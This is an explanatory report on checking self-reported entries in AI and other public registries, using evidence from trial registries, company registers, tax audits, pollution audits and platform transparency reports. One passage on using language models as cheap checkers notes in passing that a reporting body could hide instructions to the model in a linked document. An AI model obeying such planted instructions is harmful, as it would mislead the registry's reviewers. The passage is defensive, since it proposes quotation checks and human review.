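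The second rule is the most useful because, without it, promises in an entry have no due date. In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record for a tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that the police listed 46 risk factors in the record and promised to add an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment. They had put the tool on hold, but readers could learn this only from other sources. If the record had included a due date, the software could have reminded the police.

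Rules work well on honest mistakes, because the person filing sees the error message and corrects the entry. Someone who wants to mislead can use the same message to learn which answer will pass. Rules also miss careful lies. Another fraud that Tax Policy Associates investigated had 128 pages of detailed fake accounts and an invented auditor, and a check for absurd totals would not have caught it.

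### Staff review

After the automatic checks, staff at ClinicalTrials.gov read the results that sponsors submit, looking for apparent errors and inconsistencies and for anything a reader of medical journals couldn't understand. They classify each finding as either advisory or a major issue, and the sponsor has to correct or address the major issues. In a report on the years since 2005, the National Library of Medicine listed building the criteria, process and software for this review among its three main areas of development.

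In *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, Dobbins, Cox and colleagues, who worked for ClinicalTrials.gov, reported the major issues staff found during four weeks of 2015. Of 358 first submissions, 240 (67%) had at least one major issue, although all had passed the automatic checks. The researchers then sorted the issues in 215 submissions into categories. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for an AI registry.

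| Commonest major issues | Share of 215 submissions | What it might look like in an AI registry |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid or inconsistent unit of measure | 40% | "Accuracy: 94", with no unit |
| Too little information about a scale | 26% | "Risk score of 4", with no range |
| Internal inconsistency | 24% | A "pilot" that every office uses |
| Written results or conclusions | 22% | "Greatly improves service", in a field for the tool's outputs |
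| Unclear baseline or outcome measure | 20% | "Halves errors", with no earlier error rate |

A reviewer can find all of these problems by reading the entry alone, which makes the review affordable. But a sponsor who enters false numbers that are clear and consistent will pass, and staff can't review results that sponsors never submit.

Companies averaged 1.9 kinds of major issue per submission, and universities and other non-industry sponsors averaged 2.5. This is probably because companies have staff who file results regularly. If self-interest caused these errors, one might expect companies to make more of them, since they have more money at stake in a trial. Helping sponsors with the form would therefore do more good than penalizing them for these errors. The help could be quite short, since 12 of the 37 categories accounted for 85% of the issues.

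Less evidence shows that review improves the final entry. Sponsors have to address each major issue, so review should remove the faults that staff recognise. But Dobbins and colleagues did not compare the entries before and after correction. They also had a second person check the first reviewer's findings instead of reviewing the entries independently, so the study doesn't show how often two reviewers would find the same faults.

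Studies suggest that trial registration entries, which sponsors write before they have any results, have improved somewhat. *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials* found contradictions in the study design fields of 2.6% of records from 2012, compared with 9.3% in 2008 and 2009. Automatic rules catch contradictions better than other errors, so the fall can't be credited to human reviewers. But only 54% of the treatments in ClinicalTrials.gov records had all the specifics, such as the dose. The figure was 100% in a small sample from the Australian and New Zealand registry and 14.3% in the EU's register, so the way a registry is run probably matters a lot, though the sponsors and trials differ too.

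Staff at the Research Registry, which accepts types of medical study that often go unregistered, reviewed its entries every week. *The First 500 Registrations to the Research Registry®* reports that they deleted 88 entries, 80 because the researcher had chosen the wrong type of study and eight because they were duplicates. The median quality score rose from four out of nine for the first 50 registrations to nine out of nine for the last 50. There was no comparison group, and scorers agreed on only 332 of the 500 entries, but a rise that large is hard to explain by disagreement between scorers.

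For an AI registry, the most valuable thing staff could check would be whether an answer is about the particular tool, which no rule can check well. A reviewer who read the Justice Department's stock explanation for the third time would have sent back the other 29 entries that used it.

### Proof of identity

Proof of identity shows only whether the person named in an entry exists and agreed to be there. The UK's Companies House is the best test case, because for years it required almost no proof of identity. Tax Policy Associates recounts that one company listed an officer called "Adolf Tooth Fairy Hitler", and that a flat owner in Cardiff received tax bills for 11,000 Chinese firms. IFC Review's *UK dead directors on records listed at Companies House* reports that the data firm LexisNexis Risk Solutions found dead people listed as directors when it checked part of the register in 2022.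 The anti-corruption group Global Witness found companies apparently controlled by children under two, and 336,224 companies that declared no controlling owner. Some of those declarations would be true, because the law generally counts only people with more than 25% of the shares or votes.

Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025, with a year for existing companies to comply. Directors must now prove who they are, through the government's login system or an authorised agent, before their company can be registered. People who control a company have 14 days after it registers to do the same.

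These checks would stop only some of the false entries that people had found.

| False entry found earlier | Does proof of identity stop it? |
|---|---|
| An invented director | Yes |
| A dead director | Yes, because someone has to complete the check |
| A stranger's address | Not directly |
| A baby who controls a company | Not necessarily, because the child may be real and own the shares |
| A company that declares no owner | No, because there is nobody to check |
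| A company with £100 trillion | No, but a rule on implausible totals would |
| A real person who lends their name | No |

The last kind may become more common. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes directors, often recruited through Facebook, who front companies they don't control. It predicts that fraudsters will recruit more of them once fake identities become difficult to register. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* says that most disputes over company ownership are about whether the named person really has control, and that few involve a stolen identity.

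The first results are mostly about compliance. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of live companies had complied after a year, with more than 12 million appointments verified. In its own survey, 86% of customers found the process straightforward. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives more exact figures: 88.1% were compliant and another 11.4% were on a route to "compliance or enforcement". The second group includes both people who are late and people who can't prove who they are. Companies with false directors are presumably overrepresented in it, so the 88.1% is weak evidence about fraud. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first prosecutions in September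 2026.

Companies House also reported more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people who control companies. The corrections equal about 0.6% of the verified appointments, and many were probably misspelt names or wrong dates of birth. Neither count shows how many false directors have left the register. To find out, someone could rerun the earlier searches for dead directors and fake banks and compare the totals.

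Proof of identity also fails if the website lets the wrong person edit an entry. In March 2026 Tax Policy Associates described a flaw that for five months had let outsiders open the private dashboard of any of the five million registered companies. They could have changed the details of companies and directors, including directors who had proved their identity.

Some AI registries need this check more than others. People are unlikely to file US inventory entries in NASA's name, and a government email address is probably enough proof. The check matters more on model hubs, where anyone can upload a model under a name that resembles a known developer's, and in the EU's high-risk database, where private providers enter their own data. The AI equivalent of a borrowed director is an employee or outside consultant who signs for a system they have never seen. Confirming that the person works on the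 system would address this better than checking a passport.

### Approval before listing in China

China's system goes much further. Companies must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching public AI services that can influence public opinion. According to Pi and colleagues, this in practice covers all public-facing AI services. The company submits its business licence, the identity documents of its legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm, proof of that person's employment and a letter of commitment. It also assesses its own security using a template for its type of algorithm. Developers of large models also submit their data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions, and their local CAC office consults them repeatedly and runs tests.

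A service that passes gets a filing number, and an app that uses someone else's filed model goes through a lighter registration. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* reports that services already online must prominently display the model's name and number, and that there were 796 filed services and 481 registered apps at the end of February 2026. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which helps foreign firms publish apps in China, gives totals of 988 and 598 by the end of June. A separate, broader list of algorithms had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025.

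The filing number helps expose missing entries, which other submission checks can't detect. Anyone can see when an app has no number, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that app stores must verify compliance before they list a service. The regulator can take unfiled services offline, but it is more likely to do so if they have many users or produce illegal content, so small services may stay off the registry for some time.

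By contrast, a British public body can use an algorithmic tool even if it fails to publish the tool's record, and nobody outside the body reviews the record. Britain's system is meant to inform the public about government tools, while China's is meant to control what private companies launch.

China's approval is still weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the file is the company's own assessment, and Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify the technical material or whether they have the capacity to. Some local governments also pay companies for successful registrations. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. These payments give companies a reason to split one product into several entries, although 76% of the organisations on the broader list had only one entry.

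Outsiders can do very little to test the result, because the CAC does not publish the security assessments or test results. It publishes its lists of approved algorithms as Word documents, with the name, type, owner, application, purpose and number of each one. A Chinese entry therefore shows that a regulator accepted the filing, while a British entry gives far more detail about the tool but relies solely on the public body's own account.

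## Comparing entries with records made by someone else

Records made by someone else can expose plausible false entries that pass checks on submission. An agency that wants its translation tool to look like a small trial can write "pilot" in the inventory, but it can't easily alter the vendor's invoices. Such records also discourage false entries if the reporting body expects someone to compare them with the registry.

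### Danish income tax

The best evidence for that discouraging effect comes from Danish tax returns. Employers and banks tell the tax authority what they paid each person, while self-employed people report much of their income with nobody to confirm it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

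Danish tax auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and similar bodies had also reported, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Overall evasion was modest because most income in Denmark is also reported by someone else. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither changed what people declared of their other income, presumably because there was almost nothing left to correct.

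The experiment assigned audits and letters at random but not types of income, and people who choose to work for themselves may also be more willing to cheat. Kleven and colleagues still lean towards the view that taxpayers are unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat.

Two features of the Danish system are missing from AI registries. Every taxpayer has a personal number that the employer, the bank and the tax authority all use, so a computer can match their records. Employers also have a reason to report wages in full, because they deduct wages from their taxable profits. A software vendor has no such reason to contradict a government customer, and may well have drafted the description that the agency pasted into its entry. When two records agree, a checker should find out whether one was copied from the other.

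### Nursing home staffing

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that pays for much of older Americans' care, rates US nursing homes from one to five stars. Until April 2018, it based the staffing part of the rating on each home's own unverified report covering the two weeks before an inspection. It then switched to a second source, daily payroll records. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* compared the two methods for more than 14,000 homes. Staffing was lower under the new method at seven in ten, and the average fall was 12%.

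CMS discouraged the comparison because the methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. A spokesman for the homes' trade association likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The objection is reasonable, but new counting rules alone would not obviously affect some kinds of owner more than others. Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt examined 15,399 homes, and the McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports that the gap between self-reports and payroll was widest at for-profit homes and narrowest at government-run ones, as one would expect if self-interest played a part.

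Some of the inflated reports were probably accurate for the weeks they covered. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) reports that payroll data show staffing rising around an inspection and returning to normal after the inspectors leave. A home that brought in extra nurses for those two weeks could report them truthfully, and an auditor who checked the report against the rota for the same fortnight would have found nothing wrong. The payroll records helped mainly because they covered the whole year. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes had at least one day with no registered nurse. An AI registry that asks whether staff review a tool's outputs has the same weakness if the true answer changes from week to week.

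Many nursing homes kept their star rating when better data lowered their recorded staffing, because CMS awards stars by comparing homes with each other.

Payroll data is also not fully independent, because the homes submit it themselves. Federal auditors checked registered nurses' hours for March 2024 (HHS Office of Inspector General, *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information*, 2026). In 45 of 100 sampled items, the homes' records did not support the hours they reported, and in two more the homes supplied no documents. The auditors estimated that about 938,000 hours nationally, or 5%, lacked proper support.

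Nobody had worked some of those hours. Others were meal breaks, training or off-site work, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people. CMS's *PBJ Policy Manual FAQ* (2018) explains that homes must deduct 30 minutes for a meal even from a nurse who worked through it, because payroll can't show how much of the break someone spent working. A home that copied its payroll would therefore break the rule without meaning to. Anyone who checks AI entries against a second source will also find differences in definitions, and should read both sets before accusing anybody.

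Stan Hugo kept his own count of aides at the Beechtree Center, the nursing home in Ithaca, New York, where his wife lived. The home's payroll records were close to what it had previously reported. On each visit, Hugo counted the aides he saw, photographed the official staffing log in the lobby and compared the two. One Sunday he counted two aides for 40 residents, half the average staffing that Medicare listed for the home. The average may have been correct and still been no help to residents on weekends. People subject to an AI tool can do similar checks, for example by noting whether airport staff really treat face matching as optional.

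### Pollution reports and Benford's law

In the US Toxics Release Inventory, industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures and also runs monitors that measure chemicals in the air. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with the monitor readings and found that large drops in reported emissions did not always coincide with similar drops in measured concentrations.

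Such a mismatch is a reason to look at a plant but doesn't prove that its report is false. A monitor also picks up emissions from traffic, other factories and plants too small to report, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions away from it. The comparison works better for a whole region over several years than for one plant in one year.

De Marchi and Hamilton's other test needs no monitor beside the plant. In many sets of real figures, low first digits are much commoner than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit d:

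share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of figures should begin with 1, 7.9% with 5 and 4.6% with 9, because a quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000. Figures that range from tens to millions therefore tend to start with low digits. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly or favour round amounts.

Suppose 200 plants report their emissions, and 40 of the figures begin with 5. Benford's law predicts about 16, and chance would normally shift that by about four either way. Forty is far outside that range, so someone should check those 40 reports.

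Entries that don't fit Benford's law may still be honest. A plant manager who can't measure a leak and estimates it at "about 500 pounds" skews the digits in the same way as one who made the figure up. The law also fails for figures that cover a narrow range, such as percentages or people's ages, and a minimum reporting threshold will distort the digits. De Marchi and Hamilton partly addressed this by first checking whether the monitor readings had the expected declining pattern of first digits, and only expecting it in the plants' reports if they did. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the pattern.

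The test can also miss large lies, because it detects invented numbers much better than real ones that have been altered. If every plant reported exactly half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, since multiplying all the figures by the same number doesn't change whether they follow it.

Self-reported data that fail a check once may become more accurate later. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the law to lead reports over time and concluded that the reports had become more accurate, which they describe as a puzzle.

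This test would work on few AI registries today. The US inventory consists mostly of text and fixed categories, and there are only 60 Hiroshima reports, which is too few. Even if each report contained one suitable figure, anywhere from 11 to 25 of those figures could begin with 1 by chance. The test would suit a registry that collected thousands of large counts, such as the number of decisions each tool made in a year.

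### Two reports from the same platform

The EU's Digital Services Act makes large online platforms report their content moderation twice. They send a record of each decision, such as removing a post, to a public Transparency Database, and they also publish periodic reports with totals. Platforms write both, so neither is a fully independent source, but comparing them takes little effort and can show that something is wrong.

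*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, using all 630 million records the platforms had sent. The reports were the first to follow a standard EU template. The table shows the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their rules, which should be about the same in both places.

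| Platform | Records in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

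For actions that began with an outsider's notice of illegal content, the database sometimes holds more records than the platform's report counts. Snapchat sent the database 1,755,538 such records but counted only 2,961 in its report. It may have misfiled decisions it made on its own initiative under this heading, but that can't be the whole explanation, because all of Snapchat's records together come to 2.45 million, far below the 19.79 million in its report.

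Where the counts of own-initiative actions differ a lot, the report always has the higher number. Platforms can report a total in one line, but the database needs a separate record for every action, so they may have skipped some records to save work. The gaps for outside notices go in both directions, which looks more like confusion over categories.

X's records would fail a check even without a comparison to other records. Nearly all of the roughly 218,000 records label the content as synthetic media, and X claims to have handled practically all of it without automation on the day users posted it. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. They found X's report much more detailed and consistent than its records, and suspect that separate teams produce the report and the records.

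Publicizing these problems has not fixed them. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), covered the database's first 100 days and found X the most inconsistent of the eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation elsewhere while marking none of their records as fully automated, and they were still doing so in late 2025. One reason may be that the database gives platforms a lot of discretion in how they report, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) argues. The standard template made the reports easier to compare but did not settle what counts as "automated".

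When the two accounts disagree, a reader can't tell which is right, and if a platform leaves an action out of both, the reader can't see it at all. A regulator could also compare both accounts with the platform's internal data, as Trujillo and colleagues describe in their summary of *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

A truly independent source exposed one of the most striking errors. Platforms must report how many people and businesses use them in each EU country, and Google reported 47 million monthly users of YouTube in the Netherlands. Trujillo and colleagues added up the country's 18 million residents, 8.5 million enterprises and 2 million monthly foreign tourists, and got 28.5 million. Google blamed vague EU guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although its figures were for signed-in users. Google accepts in its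 report that users should not generally exceed residents plus enterprises.

Registry operators can use official statistics to set upper limits on reported figures in the same way. A tool cannot have more staff users than the agency has staff, and a hospital cannot screen more patients than it sees. Official statistics are free, and the reporting body did not produce them.

### Second sources for AI entries

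For AI registries, the useful records are mostly ordinary paperwork. The table lists the main ones.

| Record | What it can contradict | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or purchase order | A wrong vendor, a "pilot" with licences for everyone, or a missing tool | AI can be part of a larger purchase, and buying a tool doesn't show that anyone uses it |
| Privacy notice | A claim that a tool uses no personal information | One notice may cover many tools, and the agency wrote it |
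| Budget line | A "retired" tool that still costs money | Lines are broad, and payments can continue after use ends |
| Vendor's customer list | The absence of an entry | Vendors exaggerate and rarely remove old customers |
| Link in the entry | A claim that a document exists | A website redesign breaks good links too |

Checking links takes the least work of these checks because a script can do it overnight. But most of the bad evaluation links that Aaronson found in OECD.AI led to working pages, so someone also has to read the pages that load.

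Contracts are more work, but a checker can use them both to look for the purchase behind an entry and to look for purchased tools that have no entry. An order for ICE's translation service might have shown that its entry was out of date long before DHS corrected it.

Privacy notices can help check some of the most doubtful answers, such as the VA's claim that its Care Assessment Needs Score involved no personal information. US agencies must publish a "system of records notice" when they keep files on people that staff can look up by name or number. If such a notice covers the records used to calculate the score, either the VA's answer is wrong or its staff understood the question differently.

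Lurie and colleagues tried this kind of comparison across the government in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026). They compared the AI inventory with system of records notices and with information collection requests, which agencies file with OMB before putting the same questions to ten or more members of the public. They also matched inventory entries from 2024 with those from 2025. Das and colleagues report three obstacles they met: the lack of persistent identifiers, the uneven level of detail and the inventory's yearly cycle.

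Without identifiers, a checker has to use record linkage, which is more error-prone here because the documents describe different things. An entry describes a use of AI, a notice describes a set of files, and a request describes a form. One set of files might supply data to a dozen tools, and one tool might draw on several sets, so the lack of a match often doesn't mean that a document is missing.

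Yearly reporting also causes false alarms. If an agency publishes a notice in March for a tool that it first lists in the registry the following January, the two records will disagree for ten months although nobody has done anything wrong. A checker should compare dates before counting such a case as a fault.

Most of this would go away if OMB added two fields to its form, one for the contract number and one for the privacy notice number. An agency could still leave them out or enter the wrong ones, but a wrong number is easy to detect because it leads to a document about something else. The fields would also show which tools have no contract or notice. Some tools will legitimately have neither, such as free software that an office runs on public data.

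Some evidence of AI use doesn't appear in any filing. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a pilot study that looks for signs of AI-written text in public documents. It argues that these documents show which offices routinely write with AI, while contracts and inventories show which tools an agency has licensed or acknowledged, though in a more reliable and detailed way. Reviewers could use the method to check agencies that report using no AI for writing, but it can't identify which product they used. A wrong guess about a single document would also be unfair to whoever wrote it, so a pattern across hundreds of documents from one office is a much better reason to question an agency about its entry.

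A checker can compare an AI developer's statements with each other, as with the platforms. Several developers describe their testing in a Hiroshima report, in model cards and in their answers to the Future of Life Institute. If these accounts contradict each other, the checker won't know from that alone which, if any, is right, but can send the developer a specific question.

### Language models as cheap checkers

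Reading contracts and notices takes time, and a language model can do the first pass cheaply. It is best at finding things, such as the clause in a 90-page contract that names the product, or a tool that an office lists under a different name in another language. Trujillo and colleagues describe two projects that used models this way. In 2024, Aspromonte and colleagues built a system of several language models that links platforms' moderation records to the relevant parts of their terms of service. In 2025, Eßer and Spanakis compared several models on the same kind of task, using TikTok's records.

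Finding the right clause is easier than judging whether an entry is true. A model that sees only the entry can judge only whether it sounds plausible, and a careful lie will sound plausible. The model's training data may include the agency's own press release, in which case its agreement is not evidence that the entry is true. The agency also wrote the text that the model reads, so it can choose wording that tends to pass, or hide instructions to the model in a linked document. The model should therefore always be given the second source, and it should quote the passage that supports or contradicts the entry. A simple script can then confirm that the quotation appears in the document, which catches invented evidence, and a person reads the passage to check that the model interpreted it correctly.

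A model's accuracy on TikTok's records would be weak evidence of its accuracy on federal contracts, so an operator has to measure the error rate on its own entries. Even an error rate that looks tolerable can create a lot of work. If 50 of a registry's 1,000 entries are false, and the model flags 80% of the false entries and 10% of the true ones, reviewers would have to check 135 entries to find 40 false ones.

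| | False entries | True entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. A person still has to check all 135, but that is much less work than checking 1,000. Publishing the flags as findings would be a mistake, because most of them are against honest offices.

The ten false entries that the model missed are harder to deal with. A random sample of 100 unflagged entries would contain about one of them, and often none, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the model catches everything. Planting errors takes less work. The operator takes 50 entries that people have already checked, changes the vendor in some and the stage of development in others, and counts how many changes the model flags. This measures how well the model catches simple contradictions, but it will overstate how well the model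 catches false entries written to agree with the paperwork.

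## Random audits, the checker's pay and what follows a bad finding

Some false entries agree with all the paperwork, perhaps because the same person wrote both. To catch these, someone has to visit the office and see how staff use the tool, and few registry operators could afford to do that for every entry. An operator can instead audit a random sample and warn every reporting body that its entry might be chosen. How well this works depends a lot on who pays the auditors and what happens when they find something wrong.

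### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, introduced a scheme requiring heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and it could close a plant that filed no report.

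Audit prices suggested that the scheme wasn't working. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told them that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken the measurements they reported.

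The regulator agreed to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues assigned 233 of them at random to the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made three main changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
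- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time, from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

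Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. At those plants, auditors reported 7% of readings for particulate matter (dust and soot) as over the legal limit, while 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
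|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, though the 39% in the first row suggests that some auditors were still inventing figures. In the second year 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that weren't their clients, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

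Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay without auditing more accurately. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would continue to win auditors work. The bonus probably also helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

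The researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policy, gives this as a 28% cut. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

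The dirtiest plants made the pollution cuts because they were most at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. If the regulator had ignored the audits, the new system would probably have made reports accurate without reducing pollution.

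### What a registry can copy

Random assignment costs almost nothing. Gujarat adopted it statewide in 2015, using software to pick the auditor so that neither the plant nor the regulator chooses. OMB could send each sampled entry to a randomly chosen reviewer from another agency. It would still need back-checks, because reviewers might go easy on colleagues who may review them next year.

Back-checks are affordable because they cover only a sample of the audited entries. An operator that audits 100 entries needs to repeat 20 of the audits. The second checker should work from the evidence without seeing the first checker's conclusions, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already read.

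Paying auditors from a central pool takes more money and some political will. In the experiment, the researchers raised the funds. Under the 2015 rules, plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's description of those rules doesn't mention back-checks or bonuses. A fixed fee can protect an auditor's independence if the audited body can't choose the auditor or negotiate the price. It would suit a compulsory registry such as the EU's high-risk database better than the Hiroshima reports, where a fee might put off the smallest companies. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work, or auditors will go back to guessing.

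The bonus for accuracy is harder to copy in an AI registry. Two people can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but two honest checkers may describe a tool's risks in different words. If their pay depended on agreement, they would learn to give bland answers. An operator could still pay the bonus for accuracy on factual fields, such as the vendor or the date of first use.

Visiting every plant three times a year is the part that costs too much. The AI equivalent would be testing every system, or giving every company a review with private access, like METR's. A registry operator should save such checks for a few high-impact systems. For the rest, it can ask for proof that the tool exists, that staff use it as the entry describes, and that the promised safeguards are in place.

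When a company cites an outside review, its entry should also state who chose the reviewer and who paid. Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. A review that a company commissioned itself is still evidence, but weaker evidence than a review that someone else arranged.

### Random or targeted inspections

A second Gujarat experiment tested extra inspections by the regulator, whose staff normally decide which plants to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the regulator made these inspections at a random half of a group of plants and had no say in where they took place. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the group had 960 plants. The 481 in the treatment group had at least one extra visit early in the year and a 66% chance of another in each later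 quarter.

Plants in the treatment group had more than twice as many inspections as the others, but their compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, which were the plants the regulator punished. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as a normal one.

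Using a model fitted to the experiment, they also estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about plants.

The audit experiment assigned auditors to plants at random, which broke the link between an auditor's income and the audit's result. The inspection experiment chose which plants to visit at random, so inspectors spent many visits at plants with little to fear. A registry operator should therefore always choose its checkers at random, but choose only some of the entries to check that way.

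An audit needs to include some random entries, because only a random sample can show what share of the whole registry is wrong and reach bodies that have never looked suspicious. Random audits can also deter misreporting, as the Danish tax experiment showed. The rest of the budget can go to entries with warning signs, such as a stock explanation or a downgrade just before a deadline. The operator should report the two sets of results separately, because including entries picked for looking wrong would make the headline error rate too high.

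### Responsible Care

The polluting plants in Gujarat were legally required to submit audits, but most companies that describe their AI practices are not. The US chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, is therefore a closer comparison. The industry's main trade association created it, and member companies commit to codes on matters such as pollution prevention. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, found that trade associations adopted them in industries that the public and government thought unsafe or untrustworthy. AI developers now have a similar reason to make promises.

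Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 chemical plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, when the programme did not require outside certification. They estimate that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

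Companies that pollute more may be keener to join, which would make a harmless programme look harmful. The researchers tried to remove this effect with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. The result depends on how well the chosen factors meet those conditions. The pollution data probably also came from the plants' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, so members that reported more honestly than their competitors would look dirtier. Even so, the study found no sign that signing the code made plants cleaner.

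The programme introduced outside certification in 2005, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) first reported that certification had reduced members' emissions compared with those of other chemical plants, but that members still emitted more than non-members and their emissions were falling no faster than before. In a later version of the paper, they concluded that certification had not reduced members' emissions relative to other plants.

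One likely reason is that such certificates usually cover a company's management procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still pollute heavily. The certifier also usually works for the company it certifies, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment. A buyer who sees a certificate for a company's AI management should therefore ask what the certifier examined and whether it tested any of the AI systems.

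### Late trial results

Unlike Responsible Care, ClinicalTrials.gov is backed by legal penalties. Sponsors of certain trials must post their results within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined how many sponsors had complied by September 2019, the second year in which results were due under the clarified rules.

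| Result posted | Trials | Share of the 4,209 due |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Much of the lateness looks more like disorganisation than concealment. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, probably because sponsors with many trials have staff who report results regularly. Companies reported on time more often than universities, and the US government did so least often, for 31.4% of its trials. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Some companies may have preferred not to publish a disappointing result, and others may have dropped the product or closed.

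Some results missing from the registry are available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, but researchers had reported results somewhere for 81% within five years, mostly in journal articles. Some of these trials were not legally required to use the registry. A researcher who publishes a paper and skips the registry form may have broken the law but has hidden very little.

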